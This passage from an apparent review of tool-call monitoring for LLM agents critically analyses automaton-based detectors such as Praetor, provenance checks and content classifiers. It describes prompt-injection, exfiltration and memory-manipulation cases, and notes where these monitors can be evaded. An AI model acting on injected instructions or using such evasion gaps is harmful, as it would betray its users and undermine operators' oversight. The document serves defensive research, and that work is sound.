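Cho and colleagues also built separate automata for the successful and failed runs of SWE-agent. The automaton for successful runs had 16 transitions, and the one for failed runs had 60. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared transitions divided by the number that occur in either set, was 0.206. It follows that 13 of the 16 transitions in successful runs also occur in failed ones, although the paper describes the two structures as largely disjoint. The similarity is low mainly because 47 transitions occur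 only in failed runs. There were five times as many failed runs as successful ones, so rare steps had more chances to occur in them.

To take account of how often each step occurs, Cho and colleagues also score each trace by its average surprise per symbol, as Markov-chain detectors do. Let *C*(*q*, *a*) be the number of times that symbol *a* followed state *q* in training, *C*(*q*) the total for that state, and |*A*| the size of the alphabet. The estimated probability is

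*p*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (*C*(*q*) + |*A*|)

The AUROC of up to 0.94 does not come from this score alone. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on traces labelled as successes or failures. It used the average and maximum surprise, the change between the first and second half of the trace, and two other measures of unlikely steps. It also used how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were there, and how many errors occurred. Simpler classifiers on the two software-engineering data sets give a better idea of what order contributes:

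| Information used | SWE-agent AUROC | SWE-smith AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise from transition probabilities | 0.452 | 0.719 |
| Symbol counts, without order | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| Counts of adjacent pairs | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Trace length and other sequence statistics | 0.782 | 0.690 |
| Features of each state, including message length and errors | 0.813 | 0.718 |

The automaton stores only adjacent pairs of tool calls, and these hardly improved on counts that ignore order. On SWE-agent, the surprise score did slightly worse than chance, while trace length and similar statistics did well. Failing agents often repeat familiar steps for a long time, which doesn't necessarily produce surprising transitions.

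A simpler monitor, intended to stop failing runs early, was also less useful than it appears from its F1 score of 0.904. It flags an SWE-agent run based on how often the agent returns to earlier states and how few different states it visits. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the test runs failed. The monitor's alarms were correct 85.9% of the time, only 1.6 percentage points more than if it had flagged every run.

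ATBench comes closest to a security test, because its labels distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894 there, but it had learned from examples of unsafe behaviour. A version that used only symbol counts reached 0.553. Using only the length and variety of a trace gave 0.555, and adding features that compare transitions in safe and unsafe traces raised this to 0.703. So order may help to recognise unsafe behaviour when labelled examples are available. The experiment does not show whether an automaton trained only on safe traces would flag an attack, or what its false positive rate would be.

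### Turning free-form actions into symbols

Choosing the automaton's alphabet is easy if an agent calls a few named functions, and much harder if it can write any command or program. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats this variety of actions as a distinguishing feature of language-model agents. If each distinct command gets its own symbol, almost every new trace contains an unknown symbol, but if all commands share one symbol, the automaton can't learn the order in which different commands occur.

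Cho and colleagues sorted 175 raw SWE-agent commands into a few groups, such as search, edit and execute. Running a test and running a program that deletes files might therefore produce the same symbol. Replay fitness does not show whether the groups are too broad, because it stayed at 0.999 or higher for every alphabet they tested, including one with two symbols for the senders of SWE-agent's messages. That alphabet predicted SWE-agent failures as well as one with 18 symbols, with an AUROC of 0.663 against 0.659. On tau2-bench, however, merging the tools into a few roles reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05. A suitable alphabet therefore depends on what the detector is meant to find.

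Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to choose the symbols. They do this in three steps:

1. The model reads the logs of all runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. An action category can include a target, and a result category combines how useful the output was with what it concerned.
2. The model merges categories that have much the same meaning.
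3. The model goes through each run again and assigns a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the result, to every step. If its answer has the wrong format, the program asks it to try again.

Alergia, the state-merging algorithm that compares frequencies, then learns a Markov chain from these pairs. Unlike an automaton of adjacent pairs, the chain can have two states with the same symbol if different steps tend to follow them, so it can retain information from earlier in the run. Each symbol includes both the action and its result, which avoids the problem with `result` in the email example.

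Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to 12 tasks, running each task 20 times for at most 20 steps. One of the chains had 57 states, so it had at most about seven training steps per state on average. Alergia merges states most freely when it has little data, so some details of such a chain may not reflect the agent's actual behavior.

The chains did contain useful information. A small language model completed 1 of 60 runs on its own and 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one action at a time. This gain does not measure the accuracy of the symbols alone, because the method also stores frequent commands for each action category, which can turn a suggestion into a concrete command.

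Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report testing how accurately the language model assigns categories, or whether it would assign the same ones again. A detector would need the labels to be accurate and consistent. Inconsistent labels create unfamiliar transitions, which cause false alarms, and a harmful action placed in an ordinary category goes unnoticed. The language model also reads the results of the agent's actions, so an attacker could try to influence the labels by injecting text into those results. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to use the method to detect departures from normal behaviour, but they have not tested this use.

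### Agents as probabilistic automata

The experiments so far show regularities in particular data sets. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, give a theoretical reason to expect finite structure in any agent with limited memory. A probabilistic automaton here is a finite set of states with probabilities for the steps between them. The traces in the paper consist of pairs of something the agent perceives, such as a tool's result, and the action it then takes.

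They assume that the possible perceptions and actions are finite in number. They also assume that everything the agent remembers from one step to the next, if it can affect a later decision, is part of one of finitely many control states. The argument then has three steps:

1. For every control state and perception, the harness permits a finite number of combinations of an action and a next state.
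2. Draw a transition for each combination and label it with the perception and the action. The result is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces the agent can produce, provided that the model gives every permitted action a probability above zero.
3. Add the probabilities with which the model chooses actions and the tools return results. The automaton becomes a Markov chain. If the probabilities of some tool results are unknown, it becomes a Markov decision process, which leaves those outcomes open and allows best-case and worst-case calculations.

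One of their examples is a flight-booking agent with states such as "get destination", "get budget" and "confirm". With a finite model of this agent, one could calculate the probability that it calls `book` before the user has confirmed.

The type of memory an agent has determines which kind of automaton is sufficient. An agent that can nest subtasks to any depth, and always returns to the task that started them, needs a pushdown automaton. An agent that can write to unlimited storage and read it back in any order can produce any set of traces that a computer program could list. Many coding agents can write files and read them back, so they fit the finite model only if limits on steps or storage keep their memory finite.

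The result does not show that the automaton is small enough to learn. An agent's recent text is part of its memory, and a context of 100,000 tokens (the units in which a language model processes text) can have about 10^470,000 different contents if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. This number is finite, but no one could collect enough traces to learn a separate state for each. A practical automaton must group these contents into far fewer states, and the theorem applies only if the grouping preserves every distinction that affects which actions the agent can take. Koohestani and colleagues do not test whether such a grouping exists for a real agent, and they acknowledge that the probabilities may change over time.

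Finite structure does not separate normal behaviour from attacks either, because the automaton in the theorem contains every action the harness permits, including harmful ones that the model would take only after reading an attacker's instructions. For example, if the booking agent's harness allows it to call `book` without confirmation, the automaton includes that step.

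## How well does a learned automaton block attacks on an agent?

Dang's Praetor system learns an automaton from benign traces only and checks each tool call against it before the tool runs. In three scenarios with narrow, repetitive tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%, and 2 of 100 benign tasks failed. It blocked fewer attacks on agents with more varied work. These figures are hard to generalise, partly because the benign traces and the attacks came from different sources.

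### States that hold four tool names

The automata that Cho and colleagues learned remember only the latest symbol. A state in Praetor consists of the latest tool name and up to three tool names before it. Suppose that every training session of the customer-service agent handles exactly one ticket. The learner then finds four states:

| State | Latest tool | Tools before it | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
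| 0 (start) | – | – | `read_ticket` |
| 1 | `read_ticket` | – | `write_summary` |
| 2 | `write_summary` | `read_ticket` | `send_email` |
| 3 | `send_email` | `read_ticket`, `write_summary` | – |

As in the earlier three-state example, state 1 has no transition for `send_email`, so Praetor blocks an injected email that comes straight after `read_ticket`.

State 3 has no transitions, so this automaton also blocks the start of a second ticket. Training sessions with two tickets would add three states and allow a second ticket, but not a third. Sessions with three tickets would create a loop that lets the automaton accept any number of tickets, because the seventh call has the same name as the fourth and follows the same three calls. Loops can also help an attacker. Dang gives the example of an agent that repeats a permitted call such as `read_ticket` 100 times to collect data, and suggests limiting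 the rate of calls.

Each transition depends on five consecutive tool names, four from the current state and one from the new call. Before the learner deletes rare states, the automaton therefore has the same structure as a stored set of five-call windows, with shorter windows for the start of a session. But Stide with a window of five would miss the injected email, because the email is the second call and the first window is not yet full.

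### Guards for numbers, categories and text

The learner builds each transition's guard from the arguments that accompanied the transition in training, and it treats three types of argument differently.

- For numbers, the guard accepts values from min − ε·|min| to max + ε·|max|, where min and max are the smallest and largest training values and ε is a small allowance. If refunds ranged from 20 to 200 dollars and ε were 0.1, the guard would accept 18 to 220 dollars.
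- For categories, it accepts only values that occurred in training.
- For text, a small language model turns each value into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The guard stores the average of the training lists and the largest cosine distance from it, plus an allowance of 0.05. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists and is 0 if they point in the same direction. The guard accepts a new text if its distance from the average is within this limit.

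The text guard is weak against reworded values, so Dang protects sensitive arguments such as file paths with exact lists of the values seen in training.

Because guards belong to transitions, the same tool can have different limits in different contexts. For example, an agent might be allowed to email different recipients after a summary than after a refund. But each guard has few examples to learn from. A numeric guard trained on a single value accepts only a narrow range around it, and one unusual text in the training data can widen a text guard considerably.

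### Deleting rare states

A guard learned from very few examples is unreliable, so the learner deletes each state whose outgoing transitions occur fewer than three times in total in the training data, along with all transitions into and out of that state. Other states may then fall below three, so the learner repeats the check until nothing changes. Finally, it removes any state that can no longer be reached from the start state.

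This resembles t-stide, which treated rare windows as mismatches and consistently did worse than plain stide in the 1999 comparison. However, Praetor counts how often the training traces leave a state, not how often a window occurs, so it can keep a transition between two frequently used states even if that transition occurred only once.

The program cannot follow the published rule exactly. A state in which every session ends has no outgoing transitions, so the rule deletes it. In the one-ticket example, the learner would delete state 3, then state 2, which led only to state 3, and then state 1. Only the start would remain, even after thousands of identical training traces, and Praetor would block every call. The rule keeps only states from which the agent can reach a loop. But the paper also describes states that allow no further calls, so the program presumably exempts final states from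 the rule or counts visits instead. The choice affects how many rare but legitimate steps Praetor blocks.

### How the gateway blocks a call

The finished automaton runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each session, the gateway keeps track of the current state and handles every call in three steps:

1. It looks up the transition from the current state for the tool that the agent wants to call.
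2. If there is one, it checks the arguments against the guard.
3. If they pass, it forwards the call and moves to the next state. Otherwise, it blocks the call, returns an error message to the agent and records the event in a log designed to reveal later changes.

The automaton stays in the same state after blocking a call, so the agent can try something else. In the example, the agent could still write the summary and then send the email to the right person. For the same reason, one unfamiliar call causes only one mismatch, whereas it can cause several in stide.

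### Where the traces and attacks came from

Dang used 500 benign traces of a customer-service agent with 15 tools, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The traces came from ToolBench, a public data set that Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *ToolLLM*. They built it from 16,464 functions on RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. They gave ChatGPT the descriptions of several functions and asked it to write requests that would use them. ChatGPT then searched for a sequence of calls to fulfil each request, and they kept the 126,486 successful sequences. ToolBench does not contain records of real customer service, and Dang does not explain how its calls became traces of a customer-service agent.

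ToolBench averages about 3.7 calls per request, so a typical trace would be shorter than a single window of five. A Praetor state would then contain the whole session so far, and the automaton would be little more than a list of training traces and their prefixes. The guards would also have little data, because 500 traces of average length would give each of the customer-service automaton's 620 transitions only about three examples. Dang may have chosen longer traces, but the paper does not report their length.

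For the attacks, Dang used Agent Security Bench. The benchmark that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, published differs considerably from the one in the Praetor experiments:

| | Agent Security Bench as published | Praetor experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Ten, including IT management, investment, legal advice and research | Customer service, operating-system automation, database administration, travel planning and research |
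| Ordinary tools | Two per agent | 15 to 64 per agent, where reported |
| Tool arguments | None | Numbers, categories and text |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, backdoors in the system prompt, and mixtures | Direct and indirect prompt injection, multi-step exfiltration, tool poisoning and memory manipulation |

In the original benchmark, an attack succeeds when the agent calls a harmful tool that the attacker has added to the agent's toolkit. Allowing the agent to call only its ordinary tools would stop all of these attacks. Many of the attacks on Praetor instead misused tools that the agent already had. Dang therefore seems to have adapted the benchmark, but the paper does not describe the changes.

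The success rates without a defence also suggest that the attacks or agents differed. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 78.1% of attempts in Dang's structured scenarios. Across 13 language models, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 27.55% and a maximum of 62.45%. For attacks on the agent's memory, Dang reports 72.8%, while Zhang and colleagues found at most 25.65%. The description of the Praetor experiments omits the name of the agent's language model.

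Another problem is that an automaton trained on ToolBench might block a call from an Agent Security Bench scenario because the scenario is unfamiliar, even if the call is harmless. Running Agent Security Bench's benign tasks through the same automaton would test this. If Praetor blocked many of them, its high detection rate would partly reflect the difference between the two data sets. The reported test of benign tasks used only ToolBench traces, so it cannot rule this out.

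### Results in structured scenarios

Dang compared Praetor with two other defences. PromptArmor uses a language model to filter the agent's inputs before the agent produces a tool call. Aegis (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts all the text from each tool call's arguments, including text in nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns that indicate attacks such as database injection or access to password files. It then applies policies that the operator can write.

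Dang made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack in each scenario. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded in customer service, operating-system automation and database administration.

| Type of attack | No defence | PromptArmor | Aegis | Praetor | Praetor and Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
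| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5% | 75.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 38.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average | 79.0% | 32.9% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Praetor's biggest advantage was against multi-step exfiltration, in which the agent sends out sensitive data over a series of calls. None of 3,000 attempts succeeded against Praetor, while more than a third succeeded against Aegis. This makes sense because each call in such an attack can look harmless on its own. But multi-step exfiltration is one of the attack types missing from the published benchmark. Without it, the average attack success rate would be 2.75% against Praetor and 7.25% against Aegis, and Praetor's lead would shrink from 10.6 to 4.5 percentage points.

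Dang gives a margin of error of at most 1.5 percentage points for rates based on 1,000 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful here. The published benchmark has only five tasks and an average of 40 attack tools per agent, so 1,000 attempts would have to reuse them many times. If two attempts call the same tool in the same state, the automaton's structure treats them identically, and only their arguments can change the result. The 1,000 attempts may therefore provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would.

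### How much the order of calls contributes

A plain list of allowed tools can stop attacks that use tools never seen in benign work, without any automaton. Dang found that in customer service, 42% of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts ended with a tool that was missing from the profile. In the other 58%, the agent called a familiar tool at the wrong point, so a plain list would have let the attempt through. Since 89.5% of exfiltration attempts succeeded without a defence, roughly half of all attempts would have succeeded against a plain list.

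A plain list could have blocked a smaller share for the other agents, at 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system automation. An agent with more tools already has more of what an attacker needs, so a plain list protects it less. However, Dang gives `read_db` as an example of a tool missing from the customer-service profile, which contradicts the finding that 3 of the automaton's 142 valid paths end in `read_db`.

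Varying the number of earlier tool names in each state shows the effect of order more directly. The results cover the five standard types of attack and, separately, 200 attacks that begin with three harmless calls. Dang designed these 200 to get past defences that ignore the order of calls.

| Tool names before the latest one | Equivalent window | Standard attacks that succeed | Special attacks that succeed | Benign tasks that fail |
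|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15% | 100% | – |
| 2 | 4 | 8.5% | 45% | – |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.1% | – | 3.2% |
| 5 | 7 | 2.0% | – | 7.1% |

With a window of three, Praetor did slightly worse than Aegis against the standard attacks. Widening the window to five prevented most of the remaining attacks. Widening it further hardly helped, and benign failures more than tripled.

Removing the text guard raised the success rate of tool poisoning from 3.0% to 18.5%, three times the rate for Aegis, so checking only the order of tool names would not have beaten Aegis on every type of attack. Dang did not run all the attacks against stored windows without guards, so it is unclear how much each part contributes to the 2.2% result.

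### Structured and open-ended agents

Praetor did worse in the two scenarios where the agent had more freedom in how to do its work. A dash in the table means Dang does not report the number.

| Scenario | Tools | States | Transitions | Attacks that succeed | Blocks that a plain tool list would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 450 | 620 | 1.5% | 42% |
| Database administration | – | – | – | 1.9% | 28% |
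| Operating-system automation | 45 | – | – | 3.2% | 15% |
| Travel planning | 32 | 840 | 1,210 | 8.6% | 12% |
| Research | 64 | 1,120 | 1,650 | 12.6% | 8% |

The average over all five is 5.6%. Multi-step exfiltration never succeeded in the structured scenarios, but it succeeded in 4.5% of attempts on the travel agent and 6.8% on the research agent. The most successful attack was indirect prompt injection on the research agent, at 18.2%.

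The number of tools does not explain the difference. The operating-system agent has 45 tools and the travel agent has 32, but attacks on the travel agent succeeded more than twice as often. Dang attributes the worse results to varied behaviour, which forces the automaton to permit more. The sizes of the automata offer only limited support for this explanation. The automata have 1.4 transitions per state for customer service and travel planning, and 1.5 for research. As a share of all tools, the research agent's automaton allows the fewest choices at a typical state.

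An average over states can be misleading because the agent may spend most of its time in a few states with many transitions. Varied work could also make the guards looser, since a text guard has to accept everything in its training examples. Checking these possibilities would require knowing which states the successful attacks passed through and whether they relied on loose guards.

The reported benign failure rates come from the customer-service traces, so they don't show how often Praetor would interrupt a travel or research agent. Agents with more varied behaviour should make more legitimate but unfamiliar calls. If so, operators of open-ended agents, including many popular ones such as general assistants, would get weaker protection and more failed tasks.

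### Is the comparison with Aegis fair?

The comparison favours Praetor because Praetor learned from several hundred benign traces, while Aegis ran in its standard configuration. Yuan and colleagues designed Aegis to let operators add policies for their own tools, and a policy for the customer-service agent might have stopped some of the attacks. Aegis also sends high-risk calls to a person for approval, and Dang does not say whether such calls counted as blocked.

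It is also unclear which version of Aegis the experiments tested. Dang says that Aegis detects anomalies using a seven-day record of normal behaviour. But Yuan and colleagues list behavioural profiling as future work, and their paper links to a different code repository from the one Dang cites. The experiments may have tested a later release than the one Yuan and colleagues describe, or a different program.

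Yuan and colleagues blocked all 48 attacks in a test collection they assembled themselves. They note that their fixed patterns may miss new variants, and only one of the 22 patterns concerns data exfiltration. A 35% success rate for multi-step exfiltration is therefore plausible despite the original result.

A system can lower the attack success rate simply by blocking more calls, so a fair comparison also needs false alarm rates for both systems on the same benign work. Dang reports no false alarm rate for Aegis. Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis flagged 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing "or" conditions. Praetor blocked 12 calls in its 100 benign test traces. If these traces averaged 3.7 calls each, as in ToolBench, Praetor blocked about 3.2% of calls, nearly three times the rate for Aegis. The two sets of calls are too different for a firm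 conclusion, but Praetor may have stopped more attacks partly because it is stricter.

There are no Aegis results for the two open-ended scenarios either. Praetor's 12.6% for the research agent is close to Aegis's 12.8% in structured scenarios, but Aegis might do better or worse on the research agent. Aegis checks the content of individual calls, so varied sequences should affect it less than they affect Praetor.

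Praetor is faster than Aegis in Dang's measurements. Its median delay per call was 2.2 milliseconds with 10 tools and 2.3 with 500, while the delay for Aegis grew from 8.2 to 65.0 milliseconds. Praetor's delay stays nearly constant because the gateway needs only one lookup, regardless of the automaton's size. Converting text for the guards takes about 1.6 milliseconds. The difference between the systems matters little to most users, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, according to Yuan and colleagues.

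### How many legitimate tasks fail?

Two of the 100 benign test tasks failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.2% to 7.0%. An organisation running 10,000 tasks a day could expect 20 to 700 failures a day.

Praetor blocked 12 calls but only two tasks failed, so some blocked calls either weren't necessary or had an alternative. Dang does not describe how the test determined whether a task failed after a block. A recorded trace cannot show what an agent would do after a block, so the agent would have to run again with the gateway in place. Liu replayed fixed calls and counted a task as stopped after any false alarm. By that standard, Praetor's failure rate would be between 2% and 12%, depending on how many traces contained the 12 blocked calls.

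Dang reports that 65% of the blocked calls were part of rare sequences and 35% had slightly unusual arguments. These percentages can't be exact for 12 calls, since 65% of 12 is 7.8, but they suggest that missing sequences cause more false alarms than guards do. More training data should help with the missing sequences.

Training on 5,000 traces instead of 500 reduced the failure rate to 0.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 2.2% to 2.6%. The lower failure rate fits the formula that Cho and colleagues derived. For an automaton with 620 transitions, each occurring in at least 1% of traces, about 940 traces would include all of them with 95% probability. Praetor needs more because it deletes states with little data. Dang therefore recommends using about ten times as many traces as in the main experiment before an operator turns on blocking.

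In another test, 10% to 50% of the traces contained paraphrased user requests, and the failure rate rose to at most 4.2%. The text guards can thus tolerate some variation in wording, although this test did not include new kinds of tasks.

The rates of 0.2%, 3.2%, 4.2% and 7.1% cannot come from the 100 test traces, because 100 traces can only produce whole percentages. They could come from a test set of 1,000 traces, which would be a fifth of the 5,000 traces, or from averages over repeated runs. Only the 2.0% rate has a stated test set. If the other rates come from different traces, part of the difference between the rates may be due to the traces rather than the settings. The rise from 2.0% to 3.2% with a longer history is also well within the confidence interval for the 2.0% rate.

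According to the paper, the code, benign traces and attack payloads will be available upon acceptance or on reasonable request. Public release would let others settle many of these questions by counting the test traces and rerunning the program. Until then, the only evidence for the results is one preprint by a single author.

### The cost of keeping the profile up to date

To measure the effect of concept drift, Dang replaced a randomly chosen fifth of the agent's tools and kept the old profile, and 24.0% of benign tasks failed. An organisation that changed this many tools would have to update the profile before using the new ones or temporarily stop blocking calls.

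Praetor can learn from blocked calls only after a person approves them. It adds the approved sequences to the training data and rebuilds the affected part of the automaton, for example overnight. After one update with 350 approved sequences, the failure rate fell to 3.8%, still nearly twice the original 2.0%.

Dang estimates that this would take an analyst 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. At five minutes per review, as in the earlier example, the same update would take about 29 hours. A fifth of the customer-service agent's tools is only three, so an update to three tools would require the operator to approve almost as many sequences as the 400 traces in the original training set.

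The pruning rule may be one reason for the large number. A new state needs at least three outgoing transitions to avoid being pruned, so approving a new sequence once may not be enough unless Praetor exempts approved sequences. Blocking also hides the later steps of a new workflow. If a task uses two new tools in succession, the gateway stops it at the first, and the second may come up for review only after an update. An operator could avoid this by running the new tools in a test environment and recording complete traces.

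Dang recommends such an environment for the original training too, with prompts the operator selects, because attackers could contaminate traces from live use. The profile is then less likely to contain an attack, but it also leaves out anything real users do that the operator did not anticipate. The 0.2% failure rate with 5,000 traces would then apply only if the selected prompts are about as varied as real requests.

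## Do arguments, data origin and content reveal more than order?

Arguments, their origin and the text that tools return can all reveal attacks that leave the order of tool calls unchanged. How much they add is less certain, because most detectors that use them were also trained on examples of attacks, and researchers tested these detectors on very different data. Praetor's guards already compare arguments with values from training, as the argument models for system calls did, but the guards don't check where the agent got a value or whether it suits the user's request.

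### Workflow levels and rules about meaning

The detector in *TraceAegis* records the name, input and output of each tool call, and learns from normal traces only. One test agent directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up valid symptom keywords, asks for suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress can produce either of these traces:

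`get_keywords, recommend, orthopedics, psychiatry`

`get_keywords, recommend, psychiatry, orthopedics`

*TraceAegis* assigns each tool to a level in a hierarchy. The two departments occur in either order, so they share a level, and the detector splits both traces into the same two units:

`get_keywords, recommend, orthopedics`

`get_keywords, recommend, psychiatry`

With 18 departments there are 306 ordered pairs, but only 18 units to learn. A new combination of familiar departments therefore causes no false alarm.

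This works less well for agents that go back to earlier steps. A trace is not allowed to return to a higher level, so if an agent reuses an earlier tool, the algorithm must move all the tools in between to that tool's level. If a coding agent performs `search, edit, search`, both tools end up on the same level and the detector no longer checks their order.

A language model then summarises each kind of unit as a rule, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. At detection time, *TraceAegis* first checks whether each unit of a new trace occurred in training. If so, a language model checks whether the unit's conditions match the rule. A trace that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry passes the order check but should fail the rule check.

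The researchers tested the clinic agent and a procurement agent on 300 abnormal traces each. Half of the traces broke the usual workflow, and the other half were meant to follow a familiar order but contain a wrong mapping, such as the wrong department. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, so the ones below are calculated from its precision, detection rate and accuracy, which are consistent with a test set of 300 benign traces per agent.

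| Language model | Clinic: detected | Clinic: benign traces flagged | Procurement: detected | Procurement: benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 8% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 9% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 16% | 86.3% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 36% | 71.3% | 22% |

For procurement, the order check caught all 150 traces that broke the workflow with every language model. The meaning check caught between 43% and 87% of the wrong mappings, depending on the language model.

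The clinic results are harder to interpret. The traces with wrong mappings differed from normal traces in length as well as meaning, averaging 6.6 calls compared with 4.7. Without the rules about meaning, the DeepSeek-V3 version still detected 91.7% of the abnormal traces, including at least 125 of the 150 wrong mappings. A check of familiar sequences alone should have missed those mappings.

A technology company also tried the detector on an agent that follows five fixed stages to look for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it ran the code. The detector flagged 132 of 140 such disturbed sequences, but the paper gives no false positive rate for this agent.

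### A familiar call with the wrong origin

An attack can use a normal order of calls and a familiar argument. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe an office agent that legitimately emails a contact called Lily in some tasks. In another task, an injected instruction makes the agent send Lily a message written by the attacker. A simplified version shows what a model of order misses:

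| | Normal session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Email the time of Friday's meeting to Lily's address | Tell me the time of Friday's meeting |
| Tool calls | `search_calendar, send_email` | `search_calendar, send_email` |
| Recipient | Lily's address | Lily's address |
| Origin of the recipient | The user's request | Text in the calendar entry |

The two sessions differ only in where the address came from. An automaton accepts both, and a list of permitted recipients either accepts both or blocks both, depending on whether it includes Lily.

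Agent-Sentry records the origin of every argument. It asks the agent to report whether a value came from the user's request or an earlier tool result, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The operator marks the tools whose results outsiders can influence, such as those that read incoming email. Before each call that changes something, Agent-Sentry applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features of the session, including the preceding tools and the origins of the arguments. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
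2. If the probability lies in between, an allowlist check lets the call through only when its sensitive arguments have familiar values that come from trusted sources. A new value, or a familiar one from an untrusted source, leaves the call undecided.
3. If the call is still undecided, a language model compares it with the user's request and blocks or allows it.

In Sequeira and Iqbal's account of the Lily case, the first two checks leave the call undecided. The language model then blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

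Unlike Praetor, Agent-Sentry learns from labelled attacks as well as benign traces. Sequeira and Iqbal generated 3,299 benign traces and 2,081 successful injections for seven agents. In fivefold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the other four, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of benign traces. It referred only 3.1% of the calls to the language model for a decision.

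With a tuned prompt, the same language model did almost as well alone on these data, blocking 95.4% of attacks and wrongly stopping 2.0% of benign traces. With an untuned prompt, it blocked only 75.5% of attacks and wrongly stopped 18.0% of benign traces. Tracking origins cuts the average delay per session from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. It may therefore matter more for speed and for reducing dependence on one prompt than for accuracy.

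An argument's origin does not always show whether a call is legitimate. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bills.txt`, the account number should come from that file, even though outsiders can influence it. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that Agent-Sentry cannot reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report origins accurately, although an injection may already have misled it. It reduces this risk by checking whether a value appears in its claimed source.

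Their further claim that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source is too strong. An injection could tell the agent to empty the drafts folder, which might require no arguments, or to email a person whose address the agent then finds in the user's trusted contacts.

### What the text of calls and responses adds

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors with and without access to content. The data consisted of 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks such as setting alarms and managing files. All the classifiers learned from labelled examples of both kinds. They judged each session after it had finished, so they could not block a call.

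A classifier without access to content received each tool's name, a number computed from its arguments and the length of its response. It also received links between consecutive calls and between calls that appeared to share data. With these inputs, a graph neural network reached an AUROC of only 0.640.

Zavrak then replaced these features with numerical summaries of the meaning of each argument and response. The same type of network reached 0.917, and a network without the links between calls reached 0.896, so the links added little. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best with 0.975. It used only the mean and maximum of the summaries across a session, which discard the order of calls. It detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of benign ones.

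Most RAS-Eval attacks change the arguments or responses rather than the choice of tools, so a detector that does not see content has little evidence of them. Order might reveal more about an attack that collects data and sends it out over several calls, so these results do not show that order is useless in general.

The strongest results also came from attacks that changed responses. The graph network detected 86.9% of sessions in which an attack altered both arguments and responses, but 21 of 57 (36.8%) when the attack altered only an argument, such as a file path. A small change to an argument can leave its meaning almost the same.

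A classifier with access to the text may also have scored highly partly by recognising a language model's style instead of the attack. The benign sessions came from eight models, but every attacked session came from one, glm-4-flash. Zavrak found no sign that tool names and response lengths identify the model, but could not rule out that content does.

On ATBench, which has more varied tools and shorter sessions, the best content classifier reached an AUROC of 0.784. It detected 61.3% of unsafe sessions and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Cho and colleagues reported 0.894 on the same benchmark using the automaton's states, message lengths and error counts. Content may therefore be no better than structure on ATBench, although the two results come from different logs and splits.

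### How a bad split inflates the score

Zavrak also found that results without content depended strongly on how the data were divided into training and test sets. Suppose a benchmark has 20 sessions for each of two tasks:

| Task | Benign sessions | Attacked sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm | 2 | 18 |
| Read the calendar | 18 | 2 |

A random split puts sessions from both tasks into both the training and test sets. The classifier can then learn that any session using the alarm tool is an attack, and be right about 90% of the time. But this rule flags every harmless use of the alarm tool and misses every attack on the calendar. It is also useless on a third task, such as searching a database.

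To prevent this, the researcher can put all sessions of a task into the same set. The classifier then has to recognise attacks on tasks it has never seen. Zavrak measured the difference with the same model and training procedure:

| Features | AUROC, tasks kept separate | AUROC, random split |
|---|---|---|
| Without content | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| With content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

A random split made a nearly useless detector look good. Real agents repeat tasks, so testing on familiar tasks can be reasonable for an agent with a narrow job. But an operator can't assume that attackers will favour the same tasks as the benchmark's builders did.

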